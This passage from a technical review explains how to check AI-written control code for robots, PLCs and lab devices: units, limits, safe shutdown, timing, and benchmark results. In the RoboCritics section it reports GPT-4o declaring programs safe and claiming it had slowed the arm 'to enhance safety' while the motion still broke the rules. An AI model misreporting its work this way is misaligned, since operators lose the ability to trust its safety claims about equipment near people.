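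*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,850 runs in which agents took physics measurements on virtual instruments that replay recorded data. Operating the instruments accounted for only about 1.5% of the agents' errors, compared with 36% for quantitative analysis. This is encouraging for well-described instruments, although a unit error in a later calculation would probably count as an analysis error.

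Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, loaded model-written firmware onto three kinds of real microcontroller board, with 42 tasks on each. Without extra guidance, 11 of the 126 first attempts failed to compile and 28 compiled but behaved wrongly. Short notes by human experts cut these figures to 0 and 6. A scale error would count as wrong behaviour like any other fault, so the share due to units is unknown. One task that stayed unsolved on one of the boards depended only on getting a sign right. Makers of rotary encoders, the sensors that report how far a knob or shaft has turned, don't agree on which direction is positive, so no program could be right for all of them.

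People have made the same mistake at greater cost. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SA4U*, cite the loss of a $125 million spacecraft because developers failed to convert between metric and imperial units. In that 1999 loss, of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, one ground program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by that factor, and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere.

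### How a program can check units

Dimensional analysis is the oldest method. It gives each quantity a dimension, such as length or time. A program may add, subtract or compare two quantities only if their dimensions match. When it multiplies or divides them, the dimensions combine, so a speed times a time is a length.

That is not enough to catch metres mixed with centimetres, which are both lengths. Taylor and colleagues built a tool that also records the scale. They show how it works on a fault in ArduPilot, a widely used program for controlling drones. Simplified, the code estimates how far away an obstacle will be after some seconds:

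```
gap      = obstacle_z - drone_z;       // centimetres
approach = closing_speed * seconds;    // m/s times s
distance = fabs(gap - approach) / 100; // should be metres
```

The tool writes each scale as a power of ten, so a metre has scale 0 and a centimetre has scale −2. Both positions are in centimetres, so `gap` is a length with scale −2. The speed is in metres per second, which has scale 0, so multiplying it by seconds makes `approach` a length with scale 0. The third line subtracts `approach` from `gap`, and the tool reports an error because their scales differ.

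Suppose the drone climbs at 4 metres per second for 4 seconds towards an obstacle 20 metres above it. It covers 16 metres, so 4 metres remain. But the code subtracts 16 metres from a gap stored as 2,000 centimetres, calculating (2,000 − 16) / 100 = 19.84 metres. That number looks plausible, and the drone doesn't avoid the obstacle.

To do this, the tool needs some known units to start from. It takes some from the definition files of MAVLink, the message format between a drone and its ground station. MAVLink gives distances in metres in over 450 fields and in centimetres in 35 others, which explains how such faults arise. The tool infers other units from a simulated flight. If the drone's altitude always ends up at the value of a variable called `target_altitude`, the two presumably share a unit.

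Taylor and colleagues found 14 previously unknown faults in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone program, and at least 12 of them involved a coordinate frame. But in five files picked at random, 12 of 32 reports were false alarms.

PhysFrame, a tool by Kate and colleagues, checks coordinate frames in ROS programs. It treats a rotation as a rearrangement of axes and tracks the rearrangements through the code. In one program it found that a camera frame's axes would point right, down and forward instead of following the ROS convention of forward, left and up. The programmer had converted to another library's axes and forgotten to convert back. Across 180 projects the tool reported 190 problems, of which 154 were real. Most were missing frame labels, and only 8 were wrong conversions between frames.

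Both tools analyse C and C++, and their developers tested them on existing public projects, not specifically on model-written code. For Python, it is easier to attach units to the values themselves with a library such as Pint:

```
from pint import UnitRegistry
u = UnitRegistry()
gap = 2000 * u.cm - 16 * u.m
gap.to(u.m)         # 4 metres
gap + 3 * u.second  # raises an error
```

Unit checking protects only the values that carry a unit. In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had language models describe chemical reactors in Modelica, a modelling language with types such as `Density` that let its software check units. Over 26 descriptions, GPT-4o made 50 conversion errors and mixed incompatible units in equations 63 times. Most of its programs declared the values as plain numbers, which bypassed the check. GPT-4o is an old model, but a reviewer should still look for plain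 numbers in any program that appears to use unit types.

No unit checker can detect a quantity that has the right unit but is still wrong, such as a diameter in place of a radius. Degrees and radians are both formally dimensionless, so simple dimensional analysis treats them alike. Celsius and kelvin differ by an offset of 273.15, not a factor, so a tool that records only scale factors can't distinguish them. A program that uses millimetres throughout will pass every unit check even if the machine is set to inches.

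### From the prompt to a ruler

The prompt should state the unit, the coordinate frame and the order of the numbers for every command that moves, heats or measures something. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* is a good example. Its instructions specify metres and radians, define orientations relative to the base of the arm, and work through one quaternion to show which way the tool points. A worked example like this makes the order of the quaternion's four numbers clearer than a description does.

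The same information belongs in the code. *cuRoboV2* (2026), which describes a library for planning robot movements, reports that language models had trouble with settings hidden in separate configuration files, but wrote reliable code once the settings were in the source with types and documented defaults. The simplest way to include a unit is to put it in the variable name. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a gripper reports `actual_width_m: 0.0651`, so a reader can tell that the width is 65.1 mm and that the gripper hasn't closed properly on an object 60 mm wide. Names like these also make an error such as `speed_mm_s = speed_m_s` easy to spot.

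Conversions should happen in one place, just before the driver:

```
def move_tool(x_m, y_m, z_m):
    """Metres, measured from the robot's base."""
    driver.move_to(x_m * 1000, y_m * 1000, z_m * 1000)
```

The rest of the program then works only in metres. If conversions are scattered through the code, two parts may both convert the same value, or neither may. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes both mistakes in a system that reads values from published graphs. Some graphs showed the square of the quantity, and sometimes the model and the software both took the square root, or neither did. This made correct readings wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The fix was to have the model return the plotted value and the software convert it once. The software also checks whether the value has a plausible size for its declared quantity, because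 the model sometimes still converts the value itself.

The last step is to test a known movement on the machine, since the code can't show which mode the machine is in or which way round a sensor is mounted. The operator commands a movement of 20 mm at low speed, with the tool in free space and a hand on the stop button, and measures it with a ruler. If the tool doesn't visibly move, or keeps going past 20 mm, the scale is wrong. Moving the other two axes by different distances, such as 30 and 40 mm, shows whether any axes are swapped, and the direction of each movement shows whether any are reversed. For a rotating joint, 30 degrees is a better test than 180, because a half turn ends in the same position whichever way it goes.

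Testing with zero can't reveal a unit error, because zero is the same length in metres, millimetres and inches. Checking a sensor requires two known values, because a single reading can't distinguish a wrong scale from a wrong offset. A pipette can be checked by weighing the water it dispenses, since 200 microlitres should weigh 0.2 grams.

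## Checking limits, default values and the state after a failure

A program can use the right commands, units and coordinate frames and still drive an arm too fast, because nobody told the model what speed was safe. Suppose a technician asks for a program that pushes a vial into a rack, and gives no speed, force or time limit. The core of the result might look like this:

```
arm.move_to(above_rack, speed=0.5)
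gripper.close()
while not sensor.seated():
    arm.move_down(0.001)
```

The model made up the speed of 0.5 metres per second. The code doesn't set the gripping force, so the gripper uses its library's default value. The loop lowers the arm by 1 mm at a time until a sensor reports that the vial is in place, and if the sensor is broken, the arm keeps pushing. A reviewer can see the invented speed in the code and look up the gripping force in the documentation. But nothing in the program shows that the loop is missing a limit, so the reviewer has to know that it needs one.

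### Numbers the model makes up

Chen, Su and Cummings (2025), in *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, for programs that find a path around obstacles on a grid. One of the methods grows a branching path at random until it reaches the goal. It needs a step length and a maximum number of attempts, and the prompt gave neither. The models picked different values, and small differences in the prompt's wording could change them. Copilot set a low maximum when the prompt asked for "a path" but set none when it asked for "the shortest path". That second program would search forever if no path existed.

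A language model has fewer values to invent when the specification is detailed. In *Spec2Control* (2025), GPT-5 turned written descriptions of industrial control systems into diagrams of connected function blocks. In 5 of 173 cases, it added values that weren't in the description or missed values that were. It also inferred some alarm levels correctly, but somebody still has to check inferred values.

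One successful test isn't enough to check a limit. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of model-written scripts for construction-safety calculations, describes a guardrail check whose result depends on the weight of the worker in the test. With a lighter worker, the same logic would approve a rail below the US legal minimum.

Sometimes the quantity that needs a limit doesn't appear in the code at all:

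```
dog.walk(speed=1.0)   # metres per second
time.sleep(5)
dog.stop()
```

A robot told to walk at 1 m/s for 5 s needs 5 metres of clear floor, plus its stopping distance. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls, one with help from the company's model Claude. The team using Claude told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for 5 s when the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage.

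Claude had written most of the program, but Anthropic calls the mistake a human error of arithmetic, so this isn't a case of a model inventing a number. A model could easily make the same mistake, though, and separate limits on speed and duration wouldn't catch it, since 1 m/s is a walking pace and 5 seconds is short. The program has to check the product:

```
if speed * seconds > clear_floor_m - 0.5:
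    raise ValueError("not enough clear floor")
```

In a follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher approving its commands. Four tasks that had taken the Claude-assisted team three hours took the model less than ten minutes. At that pace, the person approving commands has little time to multiply speeds by durations.

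### Defaults that come with the library

In the script language of Universal Robots' arms, a joint movement with no stated speed runs at 1.05 radians (60 degrees) per second. With the arm extended to half a metre, turning the base joint at that speed moves the gripper at about half a metre per second. In G-code, a cutting move without a feed rate uses the rate from the last line that set one, which may belong to a different operation. pySerial, a common Python library for communicating with instruments over a cable, waits forever for a reply unless the program sets a timeout.

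Defaults can also protect the equipment. A robot engineer can build a tested approach height and gripping force into a `pick(object)` function, whereas a model that works with basic movements has to choose both. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models on robot programs and found that success rates fell as such human-written functions were removed. It makes sense, then, to keep the functions but look up the values inside them. A reviewer can then write each value that affects safety into the call, as in `gripper.close(force_n=10)`, so that a library update can't change it unnoticed.

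### How much a fuller request helps

In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how the detail in a request affects the result. They tested 216 combinations of task, instruction and model, running 50 trials of each. Code as Policies was used for 48 combinations and VoxPoser, a similar framework, for the other 168. The shortest instructions named an object and an action ("throw the rubbish"). Fuller ones added the purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin"), and the fullest also added a condition, such as the limits of the arm's workspace. The table gives the average success rates of eight models in VoxPoser.

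| Task | Action only | With purpose | With purpose and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 69% | – | 84% |
| Move | 73% | – | 83% |
| Rotate | 68% | – | 81% |
| Slide a block to a target | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Change a clock | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Take out a light bulb | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 50% | 59% | 69% |
| Open a wine bottle | 14% | 18% | 27% |

For the three simplest tasks, the purpose added nothing to the instruction. Performance on the same three tasks in Code as Policies improved by 8 to 13 points.

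Ying and colleagues found four types of failure. "Nonsense" is output that can't run, for example because the model mixed explanations into the code. "Disorder" is a wrong sequence, such as opening the gripper before the arm reaches the bin. "Infeasible" means the program sends the arm beyond its reach. In "Badpose" failures, the gripper reaches the right point at the wrong angle and may push the object away or damage it.

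Nonsense failures came mostly from the two weakest models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo. Disorder and Infeasible failures depended more on the request. When GPT-4 had to put rubbish in a bin, the fullest instruction reduced Disorder failures from 8 in 50 trials to 2, and Infeasible failures from 7 to 2. Some of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a model that received the fullest instruction and explained that the target was out of reach counted as successful. That is the right response on real equipment, but it doesn't complete the task.

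The researchers also tested giving the model feedback after a failed attempt. The robot returned to its starting position, and the model received its own program with descriptions of the failure types and their remedies. One round of feedback raised the average success rate on every task, by up to 35%, in simulation and on a small real arm. The comparison group apparently had only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again. On real equipment, the model can also get this feedback only after a failure has happened.

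The models in *RoboInspector* date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still need the extra information. In *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra controlled simulated arms by writing short pieces of Python. About a page of guidance per task raised its success rate from 69.9% to 85.0% on one benchmark and from 59.3% to 85.6% on another. In one task, it plugged a charger into a power strip in 9 of 30 trials without guidance and in 28 with it. The guidance for that task gave facts that even a very capable model can't read off a camera image: how far to push the plug, that a charger tilted by 3 degrees or more never went in, and that the arm should let go only once the plug was seated.

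The newer system also turned the Infeasible failure into an explicit error. If a program requests a position the arm can't reach, the arm doesn't move and the error message suggests a reachable one.

Both studies measured whether the robot completed its task, so a program that put the rubbish in the bin at a dangerous speed would count as a success.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the code

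*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks to compare two ways of making GPT-4o's robot programs follow rules on speed, collisions, gripper direction, use of space and places where the arm could trap a hand. The robot's `move_to(x,y,z)` command has no speed parameter, so a program has to call `reduce_speed` separately to slow the arm down. When the rules were in the prompt, the model often declared its program safe although the motion broke them. It also said it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety" when the movement was still unsafe. When separate software checked the recorded motion and reported violations to the model, the average score rose from 6.3 to 7.7 out of 10. This comparison favours the second method because the same checks produced both the feedback and the score. Neither method reliably removed the places where a hand could get trapped.

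*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work near people, describes how a model can get a stated limit partly right. Its prompt allows at most 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre. A model may comply, refuse to move at all, move at 50%, or ignore the rule and move at full speed. The number therefore belongs in the code as well as in the prompt:

```
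MAX_SPEED = 0.25   # m/s, from the risk assessment

def move(target, speed):
    if not 0 < speed <= MAX_SPEED:
        raise ValueError(f"speed {speed} not allowed")
    arm.move_to(target, speed=speed)
```

This works only if the rest of the program moves the arm through this function. The version above also rejects NaN ("not a number"), a value that a failed calculation can produce. The more obvious test `if speed > MAX_SPEED` would let NaN through, because every comparison with NaN is false.

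Another option is to reduce an excessive value to the limit. Kumar's system for a simulated arm does this with every movement, and sends a zero movement if the program raises an error. Reducing values this way suits a control loop that corrects itself many times a second. It is dangerous for a single target position, because a unit mistake that turns 0.25 into 250 would send the arm to the edge of its permitted range instead of raising an error.

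### Protections that go missing

Models sometimes leave out protections that the request spells out. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on software for embedded devices, including state machines, which are programs that move between defined states when certain conditions hold. In 22% of 50 faulty results, the model had simplified the conditions. In one example, the requirement sent success and failure to different states and added a timed retry after a failure. The model kept the state names but left out the separate branches, including the retry.

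When the same models translated code from one operating system to another, some of the translated programs no longer distinguished timeouts from other errors. A program needs to tell them apart to recover properly, because retrying may help with a slow device but not with a broken one.

Models also omit other protections that nobody mentioned or that the library doesn't supply. In the path-planning test by Chen and colleagues, three models never checked the edges of the grid, so parts of a path could lie outside the map. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), a review, reports that PLC code from GPT-4 often lacked safety components. GPT-4 is old, but in *Spec2Control* GPT-5 also omitted or improvised some safety features when the block library made them hard to build.

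A reviewer can find many of these gaps by searching the program for every loop, wait and sensor reading and asking what ends each one if the expected event never happens.

### A heater that stays on

The following script should warm one litre of water from 20 °C to 60 °C with a 500 W heater:

```
heater.on()
while probe.read_c() < 60:
    time.sleep(1)
heater.off()
```

If the temperature probe's cable comes loose, `read_c()` raises an error and the script stops before running its last line. Heating a litre of water by 80 degrees takes about 335,000 joules, so at 500 W, ignoring losses, the water boils after about 11 minutes. After another 75 minutes, the container is dry and the heater is still on.

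A safer version puts the shutdown in a `finally` block, which Python runs whether the code above it succeeds or fails:

```
deadline = time.monotonic() + 8 * 60
try:
    heater.on()
    while probe.read_c() < 60:
        if time.monotonic() > deadline:
            raise TimeoutError("60 °C not reached")
        time.sleep(1)
finally:
    heater.off()
```

The command `heater.on()` is inside the `try` block because it can switch the heater on and then fail while waiting for the reply. The time limit covers the case where the probe falls out of the water and keeps reporting room temperature without causing an error. Reaching 60 °C should take about five and a half minutes, so the script stops after eight, when the water is at about 77 °C.

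This version still depends on a working computer. If the computer hangs or the operating system kills the program, the `finally` block doesn't run. If `read_c()` uses a connection without a timeout, the script can wait forever and never check the deadline. If the heater and the probe share the loose cable, `heater.off()` fails as well. In these cases only something outside the program can help, such as a thermal cut-out or a hardware watchdog. A hardware watchdog is a timer that resets a controller after a malfunction, as in *OpenWaveLogger v2026 (OWL-v2026)* (2026).

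With several devices, an error in one shutdown command can prevent the next:

```
finally:
    pump.stop()    # if this fails,
    heater.off()   # this never runs
```

When software shuts down equipment, each command needs its own error handling, and the most dangerous device should be switched off first. A device may still be unsafe to touch after it is switched off. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that the plates of a heat sealer stay hot for a considerable time, and recommends that software enforce a cooling period or a temperature threshold before a person or another machine takes over.

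### When the connection drops

Many devices keep carrying out their last command when they lose contact with the computer, so a valve might stay 40% open or a heater might hold its target. Industrial output modules often let the engineer choose whether an output should switch off, hold its value or go to a preset value. A heater should switch off if contact is lost, but a cooling pump should usually keep running, and a gripper that holds a glass bottle should stay closed. This setting is often in the device's configuration, so someone who reads only the model's code won't see it. The operator can check it by unplugging the cable to the computer while the device is at a harmless setting.

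### The stop button that works backwards

A common line in PLC programs keeps a motor running after the operator releases the start button:

```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;
```

It reads naturally, but whether it is right depends on the wiring. Engineers usually wire stop buttons as normally closed, which means that current flows until someone presses the button. The program then receives these signals:

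| | Normally closed button | Normally open button |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | TRUE | FALSE |
| Pressed | FALSE | TRUE |
| Wire broken | FALSE | FALSE |

If the stop button is normally closed, the motor starts only while somebody holds it down. The correct line ends in `AND Stop`, and `StopNotPressed` would be a clearer name for the signal. Ladder diagrams, a graphical language for PLCs, add to the confusion. *K-ESBMC* (2026) explains that a normally open contact in these diagrams passes power when its variable is true, so a normally closed button needs a normally open contact in the program.

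The technician will notice the mistake at the first start, but it is dangerous to fix it by rewiring the button as normally open. The motor then starts and stops as it should, and every test passes. But if the wire breaks later, the program reads the button as not pressed, and pressing it does nothing. An emergency stop should therefore not depend on this line.

### Starting again

If the controller stores the value of `Motor` through a power cut, the same line can start the motor by itself when the power returns. Programs that control moving equipment should begin with their outputs in a safe state and wait for an operator. A lab script that restarts from the top has a similar problem because it runs as if the plate were still in its first position and the wells were empty.

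Retrying a command after a network failure is also risky, because the command may already have arrived. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI system that plans and runs chemistry experiments, accepts a repeated "pause" as successful if the experiments are already paused. Setting a heater to 60 °C twice is also harmless, but dispensing 100 microlitres twice doubles the volume, and repeating a relative movement such as "10 mm down" doubles the distance. Before repeating such a command, the program has to check whether the machine has already carried it out.

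In the same project, a run on the real robot produced a plausible result but failed its quality check. The program recorded no result, paused the experiments and stopped. The operator then chose to repeat the run rather than discard it or accept the result.

### What to put in the request

The operator of those experiments had asked for a stop after "5 or 6" zero results in a row. When *La Agente Óptima* announced that the experiments had started, it listed the values it was using, including a stop after 5 such results and a time limit of six hours per run. The first run took 57 minutes, so a stuck run could have continued for about five hours beyond that before reaching the limit. A list like this is more useful before the equipment moves, when the operator can still correct a value. A prompt can ask any model to list every number that the request didn't specify and then wait for approval.

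Supplying the important values from the start is even better. The table lists what a request should state for four kinds of equipment.

| | Robot arm | Pipetting robot | Machine tool | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Speed, force, workspace, clearance above obstacles | Volume, flow rate, tip height in the well, maximum temperature | Spindle speed, feed rate, depth of cut, retract height | Range of each output, alarm levels |
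| Starting state | Arm position, what the gripper holds | Plates and liquids on the deck, when to change tips | Zero point, tool length, position of clamps | Value of each input at rest, including the stop button |
| Time limits | Each movement and grasp | Each heating step and wait | Each tool change and probing move | Each step of the sequence |
| After a fault | Stop and brake; keep the gripper closed or open it | Heater off; what happens to a full tip | Stop the feed, then whether to retract before stopping the spindle | Off, hold or preset value for each output |
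| After a restart | Who clears the workspace, how the arm returns to its start | Which wells already contain liquid | Find the zero point again, which line to resume from | Which values to keep, who confirms the restart |

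## Checking order, timing and feedback from the machine

A program can respect every limit and still start a movement too early. In the gripper example from Kim and colleagues, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. Suppose the gripper takes between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds to close, depending on air pressure and wear, and the model picked a wait of 0.8 seconds. In Structured Text, the core of the program might look like this:

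```
10: Grip := TRUE;
    Wait(IN := TRUE, PT := T#800ms);
    IF Wait.Q THEN step := 20; END_IF;
20: LiftUp := TRUE;
```

The numbers 10 and 20 label the steps, and `step` stores the current one between scans. `Wait` is a timer whose output `Q` becomes true after 0.8 seconds. This program passes every test with a new gripper that closes in 0.6 seconds, but it would fail in half of all cycles if the closing times were spread evenly over the range.

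The safer version waits for a sensor that reports that the gripper is holding the part, and uses the timer only to detect a fault:

```
10: Grip := TRUE;
    Limit(IN := TRUE, PT := T#2s);
    IF Holding THEN step := 20;
    ELSIF Limit.Q THEN step := 90;  (* fault *)
    END_IF;
20: LiftUp := Holding;
```

Both versions leave out the lines that reset the timers. The table shows what each one does.

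| Gripper closes after | Fixed wait of 0.8 s | Wait for the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Lifts the part at 0.8 s | Lifts the part at 0.4 s |
| 0.7 s | Lifts the part at 0.8 s | Lifts the part at 0.7 s |
| 0.9 s | Leaves the part behind | Lifts the part at 0.9 s |
| 1.2 s | Leaves the part behind | Lifts the part at 1.2 s |
| Never | Lift rises empty | Fault after 2 s, lift stays down |

A fixed wait of 1.5 seconds would cover the whole range, but it would slow every cycle, and the lift would still rise empty if the gripper jammed. A switch that detects closed fingers is weaker evidence that the gripper is holding the part than a sensor that detects the part itself, because the fingers can close without the part between them.

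The last line of the safer version also withdraws the lift command if the part slips while it is being raised. Whether the lift then stops or sinks depends on its construction, so the reviewer also has to check which it does.

### Commands that return before the machine has finished

Robot scripts, lab scripts and firmware can all start a step before the previous one has finished. The plate script's thirty-minute hold would begin too early if the model chose the heater command that doesn't wait for the plate to reach temperature. Firmware may read a sensor chip before the chip has finished measuring and get an old value. Zhao and colleagues list violations of a protocol's timing among the reasons firmware that compiles and loads correctly often fails on real hardware.

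A robot can keep moving after a program tells it to stop. *CoEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that writes and improves programs for humanoid robots, reports a test in which two robots had to move forward 0.25 metres. The program sent the stop command within a millisecond of the trigger, and the robots' controllers picked it up within about 14 milliseconds, but both robots moved about 0.48 metres after the trigger. This was a single recorded run, and the cause of the extra movement is unknown. Still, a program that started its next action when the call returned would have done so while both robots were moving.

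A program needs to know whether the machine refused a command or carried it out without the intended effect. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, makes this possible by returning the number of completed steps and any errors after each command. If the machine refused the command, the program can correct the request. If the command ran but the part it was meant to move is still on the table, repeating the command may not help, and somebody may have to look at the machine.

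### How often programs fail against a simulated plant

Kim and colleagues published the PLCWorld benchmark in October 2026. It runs Structured Text programs against a simulated plant in which devices take time to respond and sensors report the result. Half of its 100 tasks involve motion, such as bringing a trolley to rest without leaving its empty hook swinging. The other half involve handling material, such as pushing one product out of a pocket without disturbing the rest.

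Each task has several conditions, which vary the starting positions, the response times and the arrival of requests, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs. The task description gives the permitted ranges but not the values used in each condition. In one of the easiest tasks, for example, a gripper that closes in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds has to pick up a single product. The program runs every 10 milliseconds, has 15.5 seconds to finish, and must then hold the product for at least half a second.

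Kim and colleagues score completion and safety separately. A program completes the task if the plant reaches the required state before the deadline, with the required events in the required order. If the program has to signal that it has finished, the signal counts only if the simulated plant is in the finished state. A safety violation is any breach of a stated constraint, such as two conflicting outputs or a forbidden movement, and it still counts if the plant recovers.

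Six models each wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a second attempt, for a total of 1,419 cases per model. For GPT-5.5, 1,393 of these cases passed an initial check and ran in the plant, with the following results.

| | No violation observed | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

The 16 cases in the top right corner would look like successes to anyone who inspected only the finished product. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 71 such cases, more than 9% of its completed cases.

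Kim and colleagues also define the Execution Gap, the share of cases that fail or violate a constraint even though their program passed an earlier check:

Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|

A is the set of cases whose program passed the check, F is the set in which the task failed, and W is the set with a violation. For GPT-5.5, the gap is (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393, or 37.3%. The check confirms only that the program can be parsed, declares the right signals and doesn't write to its inputs. It doesn't include a full compilation or a formal proof.

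The benchmark's easy tasks involve one basic function, its medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and its hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. One hard task is to coordinate assembly, inspection, rework and removal on a single rotating table. GPT-5.5 completed 83.96% of the easy cases, 84.09% of the medium ones and 24.51% of the hard ones. The other models also did much worse on hard tasks, where violations were common.

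| Model | Completed, all tasks | Completed, hard motion | Violations, hard motion | Completed, hard handling | Violations, hard handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7 | 16.0 | 65.1 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2 | 4.9 | 75.0 | 17.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4 | 11.8 | 63.0 | 22.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 72.5 | 4.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 61.7 |
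| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 57.1 |

The violation rates count only programs that ran in the plant. Most of GPT-4o's programs never ran there, so its low rate on hard motion tasks does not show that its code is safe. For comparison, GPT-5.5 violated a constraint in under 2% of the easy motion cases and in none of the easy handling cases.

Either shared equipment or task size could explain the fall. Adding more functions to one job made no difference to GPT-5.5, which is some evidence for shared equipment. But the hard tasks are also much larger, with an average of 128 input and output signals in a hard motion task compared with 20 in a medium one. The benchmark can't separate the two causes, so a reviewer should be wary of both.

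Few failures were due to slowness. Kim and colleagues pooled 3,331 cases that failed or broke a constraint, including some from more elaborate methods of writing programs. In 2,429 of them (73%), the program never validly completed the task before the deadline. Doubling the final deadline rescued only 45 of these. The others presumably waited for something that never came, or had already gone wrong. Before giving a timed-out step more time, a reviewer should therefore check whether it is waiting for a condition that can't become true.

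### Compilers, proofs and repair loops

The more elaborate methods were four published workflows: LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC. They add planning, example programs, compilation, formal checks or tests, and have the model repair its program when a check fails. Kim and colleagues adapted all four to the benchmark and ran them with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 alone completed 61.1% of the cases in the run used for this comparison. AutoPLC completed 63.0%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, and the other three workflows completed between 52.9% and 57.9%. AutoPLC completed more of the hard handling tasks than the model alone, with fewer violations, but it completed only 12.5% of the hard motion cases, compared with 22.9% for the model alone. In a separate measurement on 18 tasks, the workflows typically needed 4 to 18 model calls per program instead of one.

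None of the workflows used results from the simulated plant to repair programs, and compiler messages don't show errors such as a lift rising before the gripper has closed. An industrial compiler accepted 94 of AutoPLC's 100 final programs, but 40% of the cases run with those 94 still failed or violated a constraint. The adaptations also omitted parts of the original systems and had fixed budgets, so complete versions might do better.

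One of the failures shows how a program can pass a formal proof and never finish its task. A gripper holds a workpiece and has to release it onto a receiver. The input `X22` becomes true when the receiver has received the workpiece. The model took it to mean that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that amounts to this:

```
IF X22 THEN
    Grip := FALSE;   (* release *)
END_IF;
```

The gripper doesn't let go until the receiver confirms receipt, and the receiver can't confirm receipt until the gripper lets go. In all three conditions, the gripper stayed closed for the full 1,600 scans.

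Agents4PLC had checked this program against properties, formal statements of what the program must do. The model had derived them from the task description without seeing the code, but it had misread `X22` in the same way. One property made `X22` a condition for opening the gripper, and the program satisfied it. The proof also contained no model of the plant, so it let `X22` take any value at any time and couldn't show that the signal would stay false.

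The checks were still somewhat useful. Agents4PLC fully verified its programs for 11 of the 100 tasks. Those programs completed 37 of their 40 cases without a violation, and the three failures all came from the `X22` program. The verified tasks may have been easier, and the check timed out on 69 others.

The error was harmless here because the machine stood still, but the reverse error would be more dangerous. If a program treats "receiver ready" as "workpiece received", it may release the workpiece or call the next part too soon. Someone other than the model therefore has to write down what makes each input true, and whether that can happen before or only after the command that depends on it.

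Four automation practitioners reviewed PLCWorld's tasks, and reference programs completed all 473 cases without a violation, so every case is solvable. But nobody compared the simulated plant's responses with measurements from real equipment. The simulation also leaves out contact forces and deformation, so it can't reproduce a part slipping because the gripper squeezes too weakly. The safety score covers only the constraints written into each task.

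### Programs that compile and behave wrongly

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of model-written PLC programs with those of correct programs after every scan. Their benchmark, CycleBench, dates from October 2026 and has 301 tasks. Each task has a reference program that the models didn't see and one or more prepared input sequences. The model's program and the reference program receive the same inputs at the same simulated times, and one wrong output in one scan counts as a failure.

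CycleBench fixes its inputs in advance, so they don't respond to the program the way a plant would. It therefore can't detect a program that waits for the wrong sensor, but it catches small errors of logic and timing that PLCWorld might miss if the program still completes the task.

Eight models wrote programs both directly and through adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. The gap between the two rates grew with program length. When the models wrote directly, it was under 4 percentage points for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, and 24 points for tasks whose reference program had more than 80.

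Compilation rates were also a poor guide to which method was best. Among the methods above, LLM4PLC's programs compiled most often, but Agents4PLC's behaved correctly most often.

One of the wrong programs, by GPT-4o, was a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move along by one place at each pulse. A production line can use one to remember which positions on a conveyor hold a rejected bottle. The task has four bits, `Q0` to `Q3`. At a pulse, the new value `D0` goes into `Q0` and each old value moves to the next bit. The reference program starts at the far end:

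```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o's program made the same assignments in the opposite order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites `Q0`, so the second copies the new value instead of the old one, and the new value runs through all four bits in one scan. The test recorded these outputs:

| Scan | Input | Correct bits | GPT-4o's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
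| 11 | Set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Pulse with `D0` = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all bits to 0 | 0000 | 0000 |

On the bottling line, the program would lose its record of three rejected bottles at scan 12, and the machine would pass them as good. After the reset at scan 14, the outputs match again. The program compiles, runs to the end and finishes with the right values.

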